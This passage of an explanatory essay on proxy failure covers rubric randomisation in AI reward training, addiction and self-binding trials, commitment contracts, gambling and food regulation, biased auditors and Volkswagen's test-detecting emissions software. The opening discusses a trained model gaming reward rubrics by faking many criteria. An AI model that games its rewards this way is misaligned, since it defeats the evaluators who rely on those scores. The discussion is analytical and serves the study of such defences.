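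A simple example suggests why the benefit is limited. Suppose one response beats the others on a single criterion worth 5 points, and another beats them on five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the single-criterion lead disappears half the time and the broader lead only one time in 32. Yang and colleagues think this extra noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, though they offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. The trick's average score relative to honest work stays the same, so randomization would do little to discourage an exploiter who can easily fake many criteria and cares only about the average.

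Overlapping criteria weaken the method further, just as extra school tests add little if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%, and block dropout gave better scores than ordinary dropout at every model size.

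### Weaker guidance and unfairness

Anything that makes a measure harder to game also makes it harder to follow honestly. In the medical experiments, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria did no harm, but the model did half a point worse with 60% dropped than with none dropped. Yang and colleagues had expected performance to fall once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

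People face a similar loss of guidance. Manheim points out that staff who don't understand the goal will see secret rewards as arbitrary, and that criteria set at the end of the year give no feedback during it. Complicated mixtures of measures are hard to game, but they leave people unsure what to work on.

The people being measured may also find the system unfair, sometimes with good reason. Suppose a hospital scores each nurse on two measures chosen at random from four. Two nurses with identical records may be scored differently, so that one gets a bonus and the other gets nothing. Using the same two measures for everyone, as Rubric Dropout does for responses to the same question, removes that difference, but a nurse who did well on the other two still loses out.

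Post-hoc specification also lets managers choose weights to suit their favourites. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to someone not directly involved, or announcing in advance how a lottery will set the weights. A lottery prevents favouritism, but the weights it draws can still be unlucky for some people. Luck evens out over many draws, so this matters much less for a model that trains for 600 steps than for a nurse who gets one bonus a year.

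## Self-binding and social norms in people

People also have to protect themselves from their own proxy goals, such as cravings. Someone who never keeps biscuits in the house still craves them but has less opportunity to eat them. Families, employers and customs also set limits, and researchers have tested several kinds of limits in randomized trials.

### Addiction as a proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that addiction and bad habits are proxy failures inside the brain. The true goal is the person's wellbeing or, in biological terms, fitness. The brain can't work out how much each possible action would contribute to that goal, so it relies on a rough signal of value, in which the chemical dopamine plays a large part. The research the paper draws on links dopamine more to wanting things than to liking them,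 despite its reputation as the pleasure chemical.

Unexpected rewards come with bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the neural connections that represent whatever led to the reward. Over time, the strength of those connections comes to reflect an action's average value, and people give more time and attention to actions with stronger connections. This usually works well. For example, someone who finds a good bakery by chance will think of it the next time they are hungry.

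Many addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal directly, regardless of whether they benefit the person, so the brain greatly overvalues taking them. Repeated use also makes the dopamine system less sensitive. The person then needs larger doses, and food, friends and work seem less worthwhile by comparison. Overeating unhealthy food can follow a similar course.

All of this can happen without any part of the brain cheating. Addiction, like the taste for sugar, can combine all three types of failure. A purified drug is new to the human environment, its effect can be stronger than that of any natural reward, as with a supernormal stimulus, and a dealer may be exploiting the addiction.

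The neuroscience that John and colleagues draw on is well established, but their description of addiction as proxy failure is new, and they offer no experiment that tests it against other accounts. They argue that conscious self-control and legal and social limits keep the failure in check for most people. They worry that treating addiction purely as a brain disease draws attention away from the legal and social limits.

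People can turn a proxy failure to their advantage. The sweetener aspartame activates the tongue's sweetness receptor about 200 times as strongly as sugar does. People who drink diet cola for the taste without the calories satisfy the proxy while protecting a goal they now care about more, although heavy use of sweeteners has its own problems.

### Why people give in

Self-control often fails predictably because people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, a tendency economists call present bias. In the simplest model, a person counts immediate costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a number *β* below 1.

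Suppose a student's *β* is 0.5. Watching videos until two in the morning brings 10 units of pleasure that night and 15 units of tiredness the next day. In the morning, both are still in the future, so the student values the plan at

0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5

and decides to go to bed early. At bedtime the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted:

10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5

The student stays up, although the videos and what the student knows about them haven't changed since the morning. The student can prevent this by setting an app in the morning to lock the phone at eleven. In the morning, the student values the lock at 2.5 units, so should accept it if setting it up is less trouble than that. Someone with a *β* of 1 would value the late night at −5 at both times and wouldn't need a lock.

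The lock can also do harm. On a night when a friend's first film comes out, staying up might be worth 20 units, and the lock would leave the student 5 units worse off. If one night in ten is like that, the lock still does much more good than harm, since it saves the student 5 units on each of the other nine.

Three writers did much to develop the theory of self-binding, which means restricting one's own later choices. The economist Thomas Schelling treated self-control as a contest between a person's earlier and later selves. One of his examples was a Denver clinic where patients could write a letter confessing to cocaine use and leave it with the staff, who would mail it if a later test found cocaine. A doctor might address the letter to the state medical board.

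The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated self-binding with a story from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Elster distinguished this from making a resolution, because people who bind themselves have to change something in the outside world that will still be there when they change their minds.

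The psychiatrist George Ainslie found self-binding in pigeons. In an experiment published in 1974, the birds could peck a key for a little food right away or wait and get more later. They nearly always pecked, but when they could peck a different key beforehand to stop the tempting one from becoming available, three of the ten birds consistently did so.

Ainslie also explained how people manage without any device, by treating each choice as a precedent. At bedtime, the student values watching videos tonight at 2.5 and on each later night at −2.5. If the student believes that giving in tonight means giving in on the next two nights too, the total is 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −2.5, and going to bed is better. Such a rule is fragile, because the student can break it just by finding a reason why tonight doesn't count.

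### A limit set before the choice

The phone lock resembles a quantilizer's *q* or a cap on the number of samples in best-of-*N* selection. In each case, someone sets a limit before the options are available because they expect the highest-scoring option to look best at the moment of choice and don't trust that impression.

Schelling, Elster and Ainslie developed their ideas to explain human behavior, so the comparison with machine safeguards is an analogy. A successful trial with smokers is not evidence that quantilizers work.

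The cases also differ in two important ways. First, the student knows exactly which option is the problem, whereas a quantilizer is useful mainly because nobody does. Second, a developer who limits an AI system is binding the system rather than themselves. Elster later stressed a similar point about constitutions, which often bind other people more than their authors. A closer match to Ulysses would be a company that publicly commits to stop training at a certain point because it expects to want to continue when it gets there.

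### Five trials of commitment

In Giné, Karlan and Zinman's *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), a bank in the Philippines offered some smokers a savings account that paid no interest. For six months they could deposit money but not withdraw it, and a bank employee visited most of them each week to collect deposits. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. The average client deposited 550 pesos (about $11), roughly the cost of six months of cigarettes. The researchers tested everyone again at twelve months, with little warning and no money at stake. Another group of smokers received cards with unpleasant pictures of smoking's effects, which made little difference.

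Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with plain rewards. They enrolled 2,538 people, who were employees of the American company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. Others could earn $650 and also had to put down $150 of their own, which they lost if they smoked. A control group got the usual advice and aids.

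Two trials in the Philippines tested savings accounts. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered bank clients an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Anett John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered an account that also required regular deposits. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. According to John's blog post of the same title, written under the earlier name Hofmann, clients who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty.

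In the last trial, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a phone app that let them set daily time limits for other apps. When they reached a limit, the limited app locked, and in most cases they couldn't override it straight away. They could change a limit, but the change took effect only the next day. This delay suits the student's problem well, since someone who raises the limit at bedtime can't use the extra time that night.

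The table shows how many people accepted each offer, its average effect on everyone who received it and how many followed through.

| Trial | Accepted | Effect of the offer | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues, smoking deposits | 11% | Quitting at 12 months up by about 3 percentage points | 34% of signers passed the six-month test |
| Halpern and colleagues, smoking deposits | 13.7% | 10.2% abstinent for six months, against 6.0% with usual care | 52% of those who paid the deposit |
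| Ashraf and colleagues, locked savings | 28% | Savings up by about 80% of the starting balance after a year | 50% ever added to the first deposit |
| Anett John, regular deposits | 27% | Savings up by 429 pesos, about three days' wages | 45% completed their plan |
| Allcott and colleagues, phone limits | 89% | Use of six tempting apps down by 22 minutes a day, or 16% | 78% of those offered limits kept binding ones to the end |

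All five offers had a positive average effect, although the savings result from Ashraf and colleagues was significant only at the 10% level. The effects on the people who accepted must be larger than these averages. If the whole effect in the first row came from the 11% who signed, the contract raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points.

### Strong contracts and few signers

The deposit trials show that a strong commitment is of little use if few people accept it. Halpern and colleagues found that 90.0% of smokers offered a reward programme accepted it, compared with 13.7% of those offered a deposit programme. Of every 1,000 smokers offered rewards, 157 stayed off cigarettes for six months, as did 102 of every 1,000 offered deposits and 60 of every 1,000 given usual care.

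Deposits seemed to work better than rewards for smokers who would have accepted either programme. In the raw figures, 52% of those who paid a deposit quit, compared with 17% of those who accepted a reward. This exaggerates the difference, because people willing to bet $150 on quitting were probably more likely to quit anyway. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits beat rewards by 13 percentage points. The adjustment depends on how much more motivated the depositors were. At the top of the plausible range, the advantage shrinks to about 6 points and could be due to chance.

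The effects also faded. About half of those who had stayed off cigarettes for six months could not show that they were still abstinent at twelve months, and by then only the reward programmes did better than usual care.

Phone limits were far more popular, probably because they were free, had no financial penalty for failure and let users choose the limit. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. But the researchers had guided them through setting limits to match the screen time they said they wanted. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same trial, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) warn that just offering the feature would probably have had less effect. They also point out that the trial took place in 2020, before short videos became so common, and that the participants weren't representative of American adults.

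### Contracts that harm the people who sign them

A commitment can fail because it is too weak. Suppose the student from the earlier example has a *β* of 0.5 but believes it is 0.6. The student then expects the temptation at bedtime to be worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 unit and agrees to pay an on-the-spot fine of 1.5 for staying up. The temptation is actually worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so the student stays up, pays the fine and is still tired. A fine of 3 would have worked. This failure comes from being only partly aware of the problem, since a student unaware of it would never have signed, and one who fully understood it would have chosen a higher fine or turned the contract down.

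Anett John found signs of this in the savings trial. Average savings rose, but 55% of the clients with regular deposits defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, so few defaulters had gained much from saving first. Most clients either stopped straight away or finished the plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but it would have caused them at all stages.

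John also used survey answers to estimate how well people understood their own self-control problems. For a given level of present bias, people with more insight were less likely to sign, but if they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. These are correlations, but the theory predicts them. The smoking contracts show a similar pattern, with 66% of the people who signed up with Giné and colleagues losing their deposits. Some may still have gained, since several reported spending less on cigarettes before they failed.

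### Ways round a self-imposed ban

Gamblers in many countries can ban themselves from betting for a set period. In one scheme that covered several venues, about a third of participants gambled at a venue on their own list, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*. Those who kept to the ban mostly said they feared the embarrassment of being caught. The ban therefore relied partly on participants caring what others thought of them, and partly on door staff, who often overlooked breaches.

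Since 2019, people in Sweden have been able to exclude themselves from gambling with all licensed operators through a single register. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had at some point excluded themselves. Earlier surveys showed that people who break such bans typically do so on websites outside the system. *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reports interviews with people who had used the register. They described major benefits but wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again when a ban ends, and international cooperation to close off foreign sites.

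It's hard to say how much self-exclusion achieves on its own, because people sign up when they are already determined to stop, and many would have cut down anyway. *A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* found 19 studies that met its criteria, all of which followed people in existing programmes and didn't assign bans at random.

### What norms do

Most limits on appetite aren't contracts. They are customs that people pick up from those around them, and they work in several ways.

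Some norms cap quantity, such as one slice of cake each, which works even for someone who can't tell when they have had enough. Other norms allow something only on certain occasions, such as cake on birthdays or wine with dinner but not with breakfast. These norms limit how often a temptation comes up, so people don't have to resist it every time they pass a shop.

Norms also preserve knowledge about hazards that no individual could easily discover. Mesoamerican cooks traditionally prepared maize with lime or ash, which lets the body absorb its niacin, a vitamin. When maize spread to Europe without this custom, poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a niacin deficiency disease that can kill. Norms can also adapt to new hazards much faster than evolution can. In many countries, smoking indoors went from normal to unacceptable within a few decades of the research linking it to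 lung cancer.

Social norms, like self-binding, are only analogous to machine safeguards. A cap on quantity is like a limit on optimization, and inherited knowledge provides some of the benefit of diverse training because it draws on situations the learner has never met. Norms are more directly connected to quantilizers, whose base distribution usually comes from human behaviour that norms have already shaped.

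Norms can fail in the same ways as other proxies. A family of five that eats cake only on birthdays has it five times a year, but an office of sixty with the same custom has it more than once a week. Sellers can also promote norms that suit them, as the diamond company De Beers did when it advertised engagement rings.

### Telling students how much others drink

The best-known attempts to use norms deliberately concern drinking at American universities. Students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, and many drink more to keep up. If students think others have seven drinks at a party when the real average is four, telling them the correct figure should reduce the pressure on them. It could also encourage someone who has two drinks to have more.

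William DeJong and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2006. They randomly assigned 18 colleges to run either a publicity campaign with accurate figures or no campaign. Over three years, students at the colleges with campaigns came to believe that others drank less, and they drank less themselves than students at the other colleges.

The same group then repeated the trial at 14 other colleges and reported in 2009 that it had found no effect. A later analysis of both trials suggested that the campaigns helped only at colleges with relatively few bars nearby. Easy access to alcohol could plausibly outweigh a campaign's influence, but the researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. A 2015 Cochrane review by David Foxcroft and colleagues covered about 70 trials of social-norms information for students, including personal feedback as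 well as campaigns. It concluded that any effects were too small to matter in practice.

These trials tested information about a norm, which is much weaker than a norm that people enforce. A student who drinks more than the poster's average faces no consequences, while a gambler is embarrassed if staff recognise him at the door. Adding other people isn't enough either. Halpern and colleagues put some smokers in groups of six, where payments depended on how the others did, and they quit at about the same rate as smokers who took part individually.

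### Do people already do what they want?

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy challenged the idea that addiction is a failure. In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, past use makes present use more attractive, and people take this into account. Someone who starts smoking has weighed the pleasure against the later consequences, including the difficulty of stopping. On this view, a smoker who wishes to quit is like a tenant who wishes for lower rent. The wish is sincere, but the person is still choosing what they prefer on balance, so there is nothing to correct.

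John and colleagues reply that this rules out proxy failure in the brain by assumption, because it treats whatever people do as what they want. Their objection to the definition is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. A better test is to look for behaviour that the two views predict differently.

Self-binding is one such behaviour. Giné and colleagues point out that standard models like Becker and Murphy's predict no demand for commitment. A consistent planner has no reason to pay to lose an option they can simply not choose. Yet people in all five trials accepted restrictions, and the phone users were willing to give up money for them.

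The phone trial also tested foresight. Allcott and colleagues told some participants that in three weeks they would start earning $2.50 for every hour they cut from their phone use. Rational addicts would start cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the later money easier to earn. Participants cut down in advance only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully act on such foresight, even though they knew about the habit and correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended.

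Other experiments have found that people sometimes sign commitment contracts out of confusion or to please the researchers, and a defender of Becker and Murphy could explain the demand for commitment this way. That explanation is less convincing for people who kept their phone limits for twelve weeks, especially as those who used the limits more also tended to report more trouble with self-control.

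A harder objection is that self-binding shows only that a person's wishes conflict, not which of them deserves priority. The student feels the pleasure of the videos only at bedtime and the tiredness only in the morning. There's a reason to side with the morning wish here, because at bedtime the student discounts the tiredness merely for coming later. Real cases are rarely so clear. About 42% of the participants in the phone trial didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and a limit imposed on everyone would have restricted them for no reason they accepted.

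The size of the problem matters too, because people can overuse something and still be much better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use but cost each person only about $4.62 over three weeks. That comes to roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

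Letting people choose their own limits avoids deciding for them, but it can still be unclear what they prefer. If every choice reveals a preference, then signing a savings contract reveals one, and so does breaking it a week later and paying the fine. Some clients who defaulted may have taken a reasonable gamble and been unlucky, but the early defaults in Anett John's trial suggest that many misjudged themselves when they signed. People can presumably make the same mistake when they decide to smoke a cigarette.

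## Regulation and audits of those who exploit people

Self-binding works best against a temptation that stays the same. Someone who locks their phone at eleven is guarding against a habit they know, but the company behind an app can change the app every week and keep whichever version people use longest. Users have no comparable way to improve their resistance, so governments sometimes put limits on the company instead.

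### Why competition can reward exploitation

In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller use "phish" to mean getting people to do something that serves the seller's interest but not their own. Akerlof explained their argument in an interview with the IMF (2015). People make predictable mistakes, and in a competitive market somebody takes up every chance of unusual profit, so if a mistake is profitable to exploit, some business will exploit it. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium.

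Suppose two bakeries compete for a site in a railway station, and one discovers that blowing the smell of cinnamon onto the platform brings in an extra £200 a week. It can now offer more rent, so the other has to copy it or lose the site, even if neither owner wishes anyone ill. Truthdig's *How Markets Make Fools of Us* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein making the same point about the book, that firms which don't exploit people lose out to those that do. The example also fits the account of proxy failure by John and colleagues, in which companies compete on profit as a proxy for prosperity, and the two can drift apart without anyone intending it.

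In *Phools and Their Money*, the economist Arnold Kling doubts the book's claim that exploitation is everywhere. One of the book's examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where passers-by can smell them. Kling points out that most people walk past, and that nobody thinks the rolls are healthy. If markets exploited every weakness, the safest course would be to avoid trade. Kling argues that in many markets, competition, cultural norms and regulation leave mostly decent firms in business. This is a fair reply to the book's claim, but it is a weak argument against regulation, because regulation is one of the three forces he credits.

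Kling also complains that Akerlof and Shiller give no objective way to distinguish sellers who satisfy a want from those who manipulate it. Rule-makers need an objective test and can't rely on a belief, however confident, that buyers would regret their purchases.

A review in The Austrian adds that trickery is unstable because customers may find out. If a golf teacher promises to take twenty strokes off everyone's game and fails, people may stop booking lessons. This argument applies to false claims, but it works less well when customers already know the truth and buy anyway, as many users of gambling machines do.

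### Machines built for time on device

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent nearly two decades studying the American gambling industry and people addicted to its machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), a video poker player called Mollie explains that the more she gambled, the better she understood her chances and the less able she was to stop. She played to stay in what players call the zone, a trance in which nothing else matters, rather than to win.

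The industry calls this "time on device" and designs for it. A player can finish a game every three to four seconds, or about a thousand an hour, with no dealer or other players to wait for. Many machines also let people bet on several lines at once. Someone who stakes 5p on each of twenty lines and gets 30p back has lost 70p, but the lights and music are the same as for a real win. Schüll (2013) cites research finding that gamblers' brains don't distinguish these false wins from real ones.

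Regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. People chose how they gambled, so the machines may partly attract those already at risk. But the pattern held even for people who had previously gambled in other ways without trouble.

At any time, about 1% to 2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling and another 3% to 4% have milder problems. Government-commissioned studies in the United States, Canada and Australia attribute 30% to 60% of slot machine revenue to problem gamblers. A casino that stopped profiting from them would therefore lose a third or more of its slot machine revenue, and a rival that kept profiting from them could outbid it for the next site.

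### Does ultra-processed food make people overeat?

Food companies also tune their products, but customers might just like the result. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) ran the first randomized trial of whether ultra-processed diets make people eat more. Ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, are industrial formulations made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The team matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told people to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

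They ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

People rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, though we might expect them to have enjoyed the ultra-processed foods more if these were supernormal stimuli, as a giant egg is for a gull. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and those meals had 85% more calories per gram, excluding drinks.

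Later trials suggest that these features matter more than processing itself. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed and equal in calories per gram. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the diet with textures that take longer to eat, although their weight didn't differ between the diets. In an interview with the consumer group CSPI, Hall described interim results from a second ward trial with four diets. People ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet full of calorie-dense, highly palatable food than on a minimally processed one. They didn't overeat on an ultra-processed diet that was low in both respects, despite its many additives.

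*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), a Virginia Tech study, matched two diets even more closely, on 22 characteristics according to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*. The 27 young adults spent two weeks on each diet and ate about the same amount at a buffet after either one. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but that result comes from a small subgroup and a single meal.

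The longest of these trials took place in people's homes. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, delivered food to 55 English adults for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects to commentators who called the ultra-processed result excess consumption, since people lost weight. Louie also complains that commentators pass over results in favour of processed food. The review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* supports this complaint. It credits the minimally processed diet with better LDL cholesterol, but Dicken and colleagues found that LDL fell more on the ultra-processed diet.

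Together, the trials are good evidence that product design can make people eat more without noticing, but weak evidence that all ultra-processed foods are harmful. A regulator who wants to limit the harm would do better to target density and texture than the number of ingredients.

### Labels for unfamiliar surroundings

A supermarket shopper has some of the same problem as a turtle hatchling, because taste is a poor guide to a sauce with unusual amounts of both sugar and salt. A label gives the shopper the information that taste doesn't.

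Chile has one of the strictest labelling laws. Since June 2016, it has required black octagons reading "high in" on packaged food that exceeds set limits for calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat. It also keeps these products out of schools and bans marketing them to children. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2021) tracked the purchases of about 2,400 Chilean households and compared them with a forecast based on earlier trends. Calories from "high in" products were 24% below the forecast, or 49 kcal per person a day. Total calories were only 3.5% below it, or 16 kcal, because calories from other products were higher than forecast and offset about two thirds of the reduction.

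The study had no comparison country, and the law introduced its measures together, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from that of the marketing ban. The study also measured purchases, not health. Still, the total sugar purchased fell by about 10%, which is a lot for a law that leaves every product on sale.

A label can help someone who is misinformed. Mollie already knew her odds, and an octagon on the machine would have told her nothing.

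### Caps, taxes and rationing for extremes

Caps work even on people who ignore labels, because they remove the most extreme options. Britain imposed an unusually severe cap when it rationed sugar from 1940 until September 1953. After rationing ended, average consumption roughly doubled, from about 40 grams a day to 80.

Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler (2024) used that sudden change in *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life protected against chronic disease*. They compared about 60,000 British adults born between late 1951 and early 1956, only some of whom had spent their time in the womb and their first two years under rationing. Early rationing was associated with about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20% lower risk of high blood pressure. Among people who developed these diseases, it delayed diabetes by about four years and high blood pressure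 by about two.

Parents couldn't time births around rationing, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of families who happen to eat more or less sugar. It isn't a randomized trial, though. Rationing of other foods ended at around the same time. According to the study, the rest of the diet changed little, but the study can't rule out every other difference between children born a few years apart.

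Taxes are a gentler limit. From April 2018 the British soft drinks levy charged manufacturers 18p a litre for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, and 24p for those with at least 8 grams. Manufacturers paid nothing on a drink with 4.9 grams. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020) found that the share of drinks above the 5-gram threshold fell from 49% in 2015 to 15% in early 2019, and much of the change came before the tax began. The government plans to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in 2028, which will give companies that stopped just below 5 grams a reason to cut sugar again.

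In gambling, Britain has capped the stake on each online slot game at £5 since April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. How much protection that gives depends on the speed of play:

expected loss per hour = stake × games per hour × house edge

British rules require each online slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 games an hour. If the operator keeps 5% of stakes on average, a player who bets the maximum on every one of those games loses about £360 an hour under the £5 cap, or £144 under the £2 cap.

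An earlier reform, in 2019, cut the maximum stake on roulette machines in betting shops from £100 to £2. Each game on these machines takes at least 20 seconds and the house edge is 2.7%, so the expected loss at the maximum stake fell from £486 an hour to just under £10. Under the same £2 cap, players can lose money about fifteen times as fast online as in a shop, mainly because the online game is eight times as quick.

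Gambling Commission figures show that online slots earned operators more in April to June 2025, the first quarter under the £5 stake cap, than in the same quarter a year before. The business did not shrink overall, but that doesn't prove that the cap failed, since it affects only stakes above £5 and the number of players also changes.

### Advertising and design rules for exploiters

Other rules restrict how sellers may get or keep attention. Since 5 January 2026, British law has banned television advertisements for less healthy food before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for it at any time. Before the ban began, the government predicted from a model that it would prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity.

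A smaller ban provides better evidence. In 2019, London's transport authority removed advertisements for unhealthy food from its trains, stations and bus stops. Amy Yau and colleagues (2022) compared the purchases of nearly 2,000 households in London and the north of England. London households bought about 1,000 kcal a week less of such food than the comparison predicted, a difference of 6.7%. Purchases had risen in both regions, so the ban seems to have slowed an increase. In Chile, the first rules covered only marketing aimed at children, and television advertisements for "high in" products fell by around two fifths. They fell by nearly two thirds after the government banned them from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The time limit leaves less room to argue about whether an advertisement is aimed at children.

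Design rules restrict the features that keep people hooked on a product. Schüll wrote in 2013 that the agencies approving new slot machines didn't test whether features such as false wins might harm players. Since 2021, Britain has barred online slots from celebrating payouts no larger than the stake, playing automatically or offering ways to speed up the game. These rules address the zone more directly than a cap on stakes does. Like adversarial training, though, they cover only the tricks that somebody has already found.

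### Auditors who depend on the audited

Rules against exploiters need someone to check compliance, and the checker's own incentives can make the checks unreliable. Akerlof told the IMF how this happened to credit rating agencies, whose grades investors used to judge mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. Once finance became more competitive, an agency that gave a low rating lost business, so ratings drifted upwards. Kling disputes the suggestion of deceit, since many banks kept the securities they had created and so presumably believed in them. But the incentive to please customers would have pushed ratings up whether the raters were dishonest or merely optimistic.

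*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. The two-year study, run with the state's regulator, covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the regulator chose the auditor at random and a central fund paid a fixed fee. Independent engineers also repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

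Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a report looks plausible and nobody has to act on it. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and factories cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

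Many auditors worked under both systems during the trial, and their reports were much more truthful under the new one. A few dishonest firms therefore can't explain the false readings under the usual system. Because the trial changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the gain came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits. A factory that can't choose its auditor could still offer a bribe, so the repeat visits may have been essential.

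### The car that recognised its test

American and European regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

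In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the gap by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

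The European Union was already preparing an on-road test, and began to require it for new models in September 2017. The car carries measuring instruments through real traffic, on a route that nobody can reproduce exactly, which makes the test much harder to recognise. At first the rules allowed on-road emissions of 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80, partly because of measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time. The test applies only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, so manufacturers still know in which weather their cars have to meet the limit.

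### Reformulating, moving and lobbying

Companies respond to rules about as inventively as they respond to customers. Sometimes the rule-maker wants this, as when a manufacturer takes sugar out of a drink to avoid a levy and even people who have never heard of the levy consume less. In Chile, the share of products that qualified for at least one warning fell from 51% to 44% around the time the country's warning-label law took effect. But the share containing non-sugar sweeteners rose from about 38% to 44%, so some companies kept their products sweet by using other sweeteners. That counts as success if the problem was sugar, but not if it was people's taste for very sweet things.

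Other companies switch to products or advertisements the rule doesn't cover. *Addiction by Design* describes gambling devices built to meet American states' legal definitions of bingo, amusement machines or sweepstakes. When Britain cut the stake on betting-shop roulette in 2019, the bookmakers Betfred and Paddy Power brought out roulette-like games with higher stakes almost at once, and withdrew them after the regulator objected. Britain's food advertising rules exempt advertisements that show a brand but no identifiable unhealthy product, so a chocolate company can still advertise its name.

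A third response is to influence the rule itself. Parliament passed the British advertising ban in 2022 to take effect in January 2023, but it began three years late, after industry pressure and repeated delays. One veteran designer of gambling machines told Schüll that the United States would never seriously regulate the industry because it pays too much tax and its lobby is too strong. The designer added that "guys like us will drive a truck through" any loophole a regulator created.

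Governments can share the seller's interest. American states have often legalized gambling to raise money without raising taxes, and Britain nearly doubled its tax on online casino games in April 2026, from 21% to 40% of operators' winnings. The higher tax makes the business less profitable but gives the Treasury a larger share of each player's losses. A Cato Institute review describes Akerlof and Shiller's chapter on politics as an account of government failure, in which politicians tell voters one thing and donors another. This is a good reason to check regulators as well as companies. Companies still need checks when the regulator is weak, because their incentive to exploit people remains.

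### Whose choices a rule restricts

The previous section described the view that people who gamble or overeat are already getting what they prefer on balance. Anyone defending a rule for everyone has to answer this view more carefully than someone defending a voluntary limit, because the rule also binds people who never asked for help.

Kling's missing test matters most here, but regulators can partly do without it by considering whom a rule would burden. A £5 cap on stakes doesn't affect someone who bets 50p a game, whatever their reasons for playing, and a ban on false wins removes only the impression of having won. Neither rule requires anyone to decide whether a particular gambler is an addict or an enthusiast.

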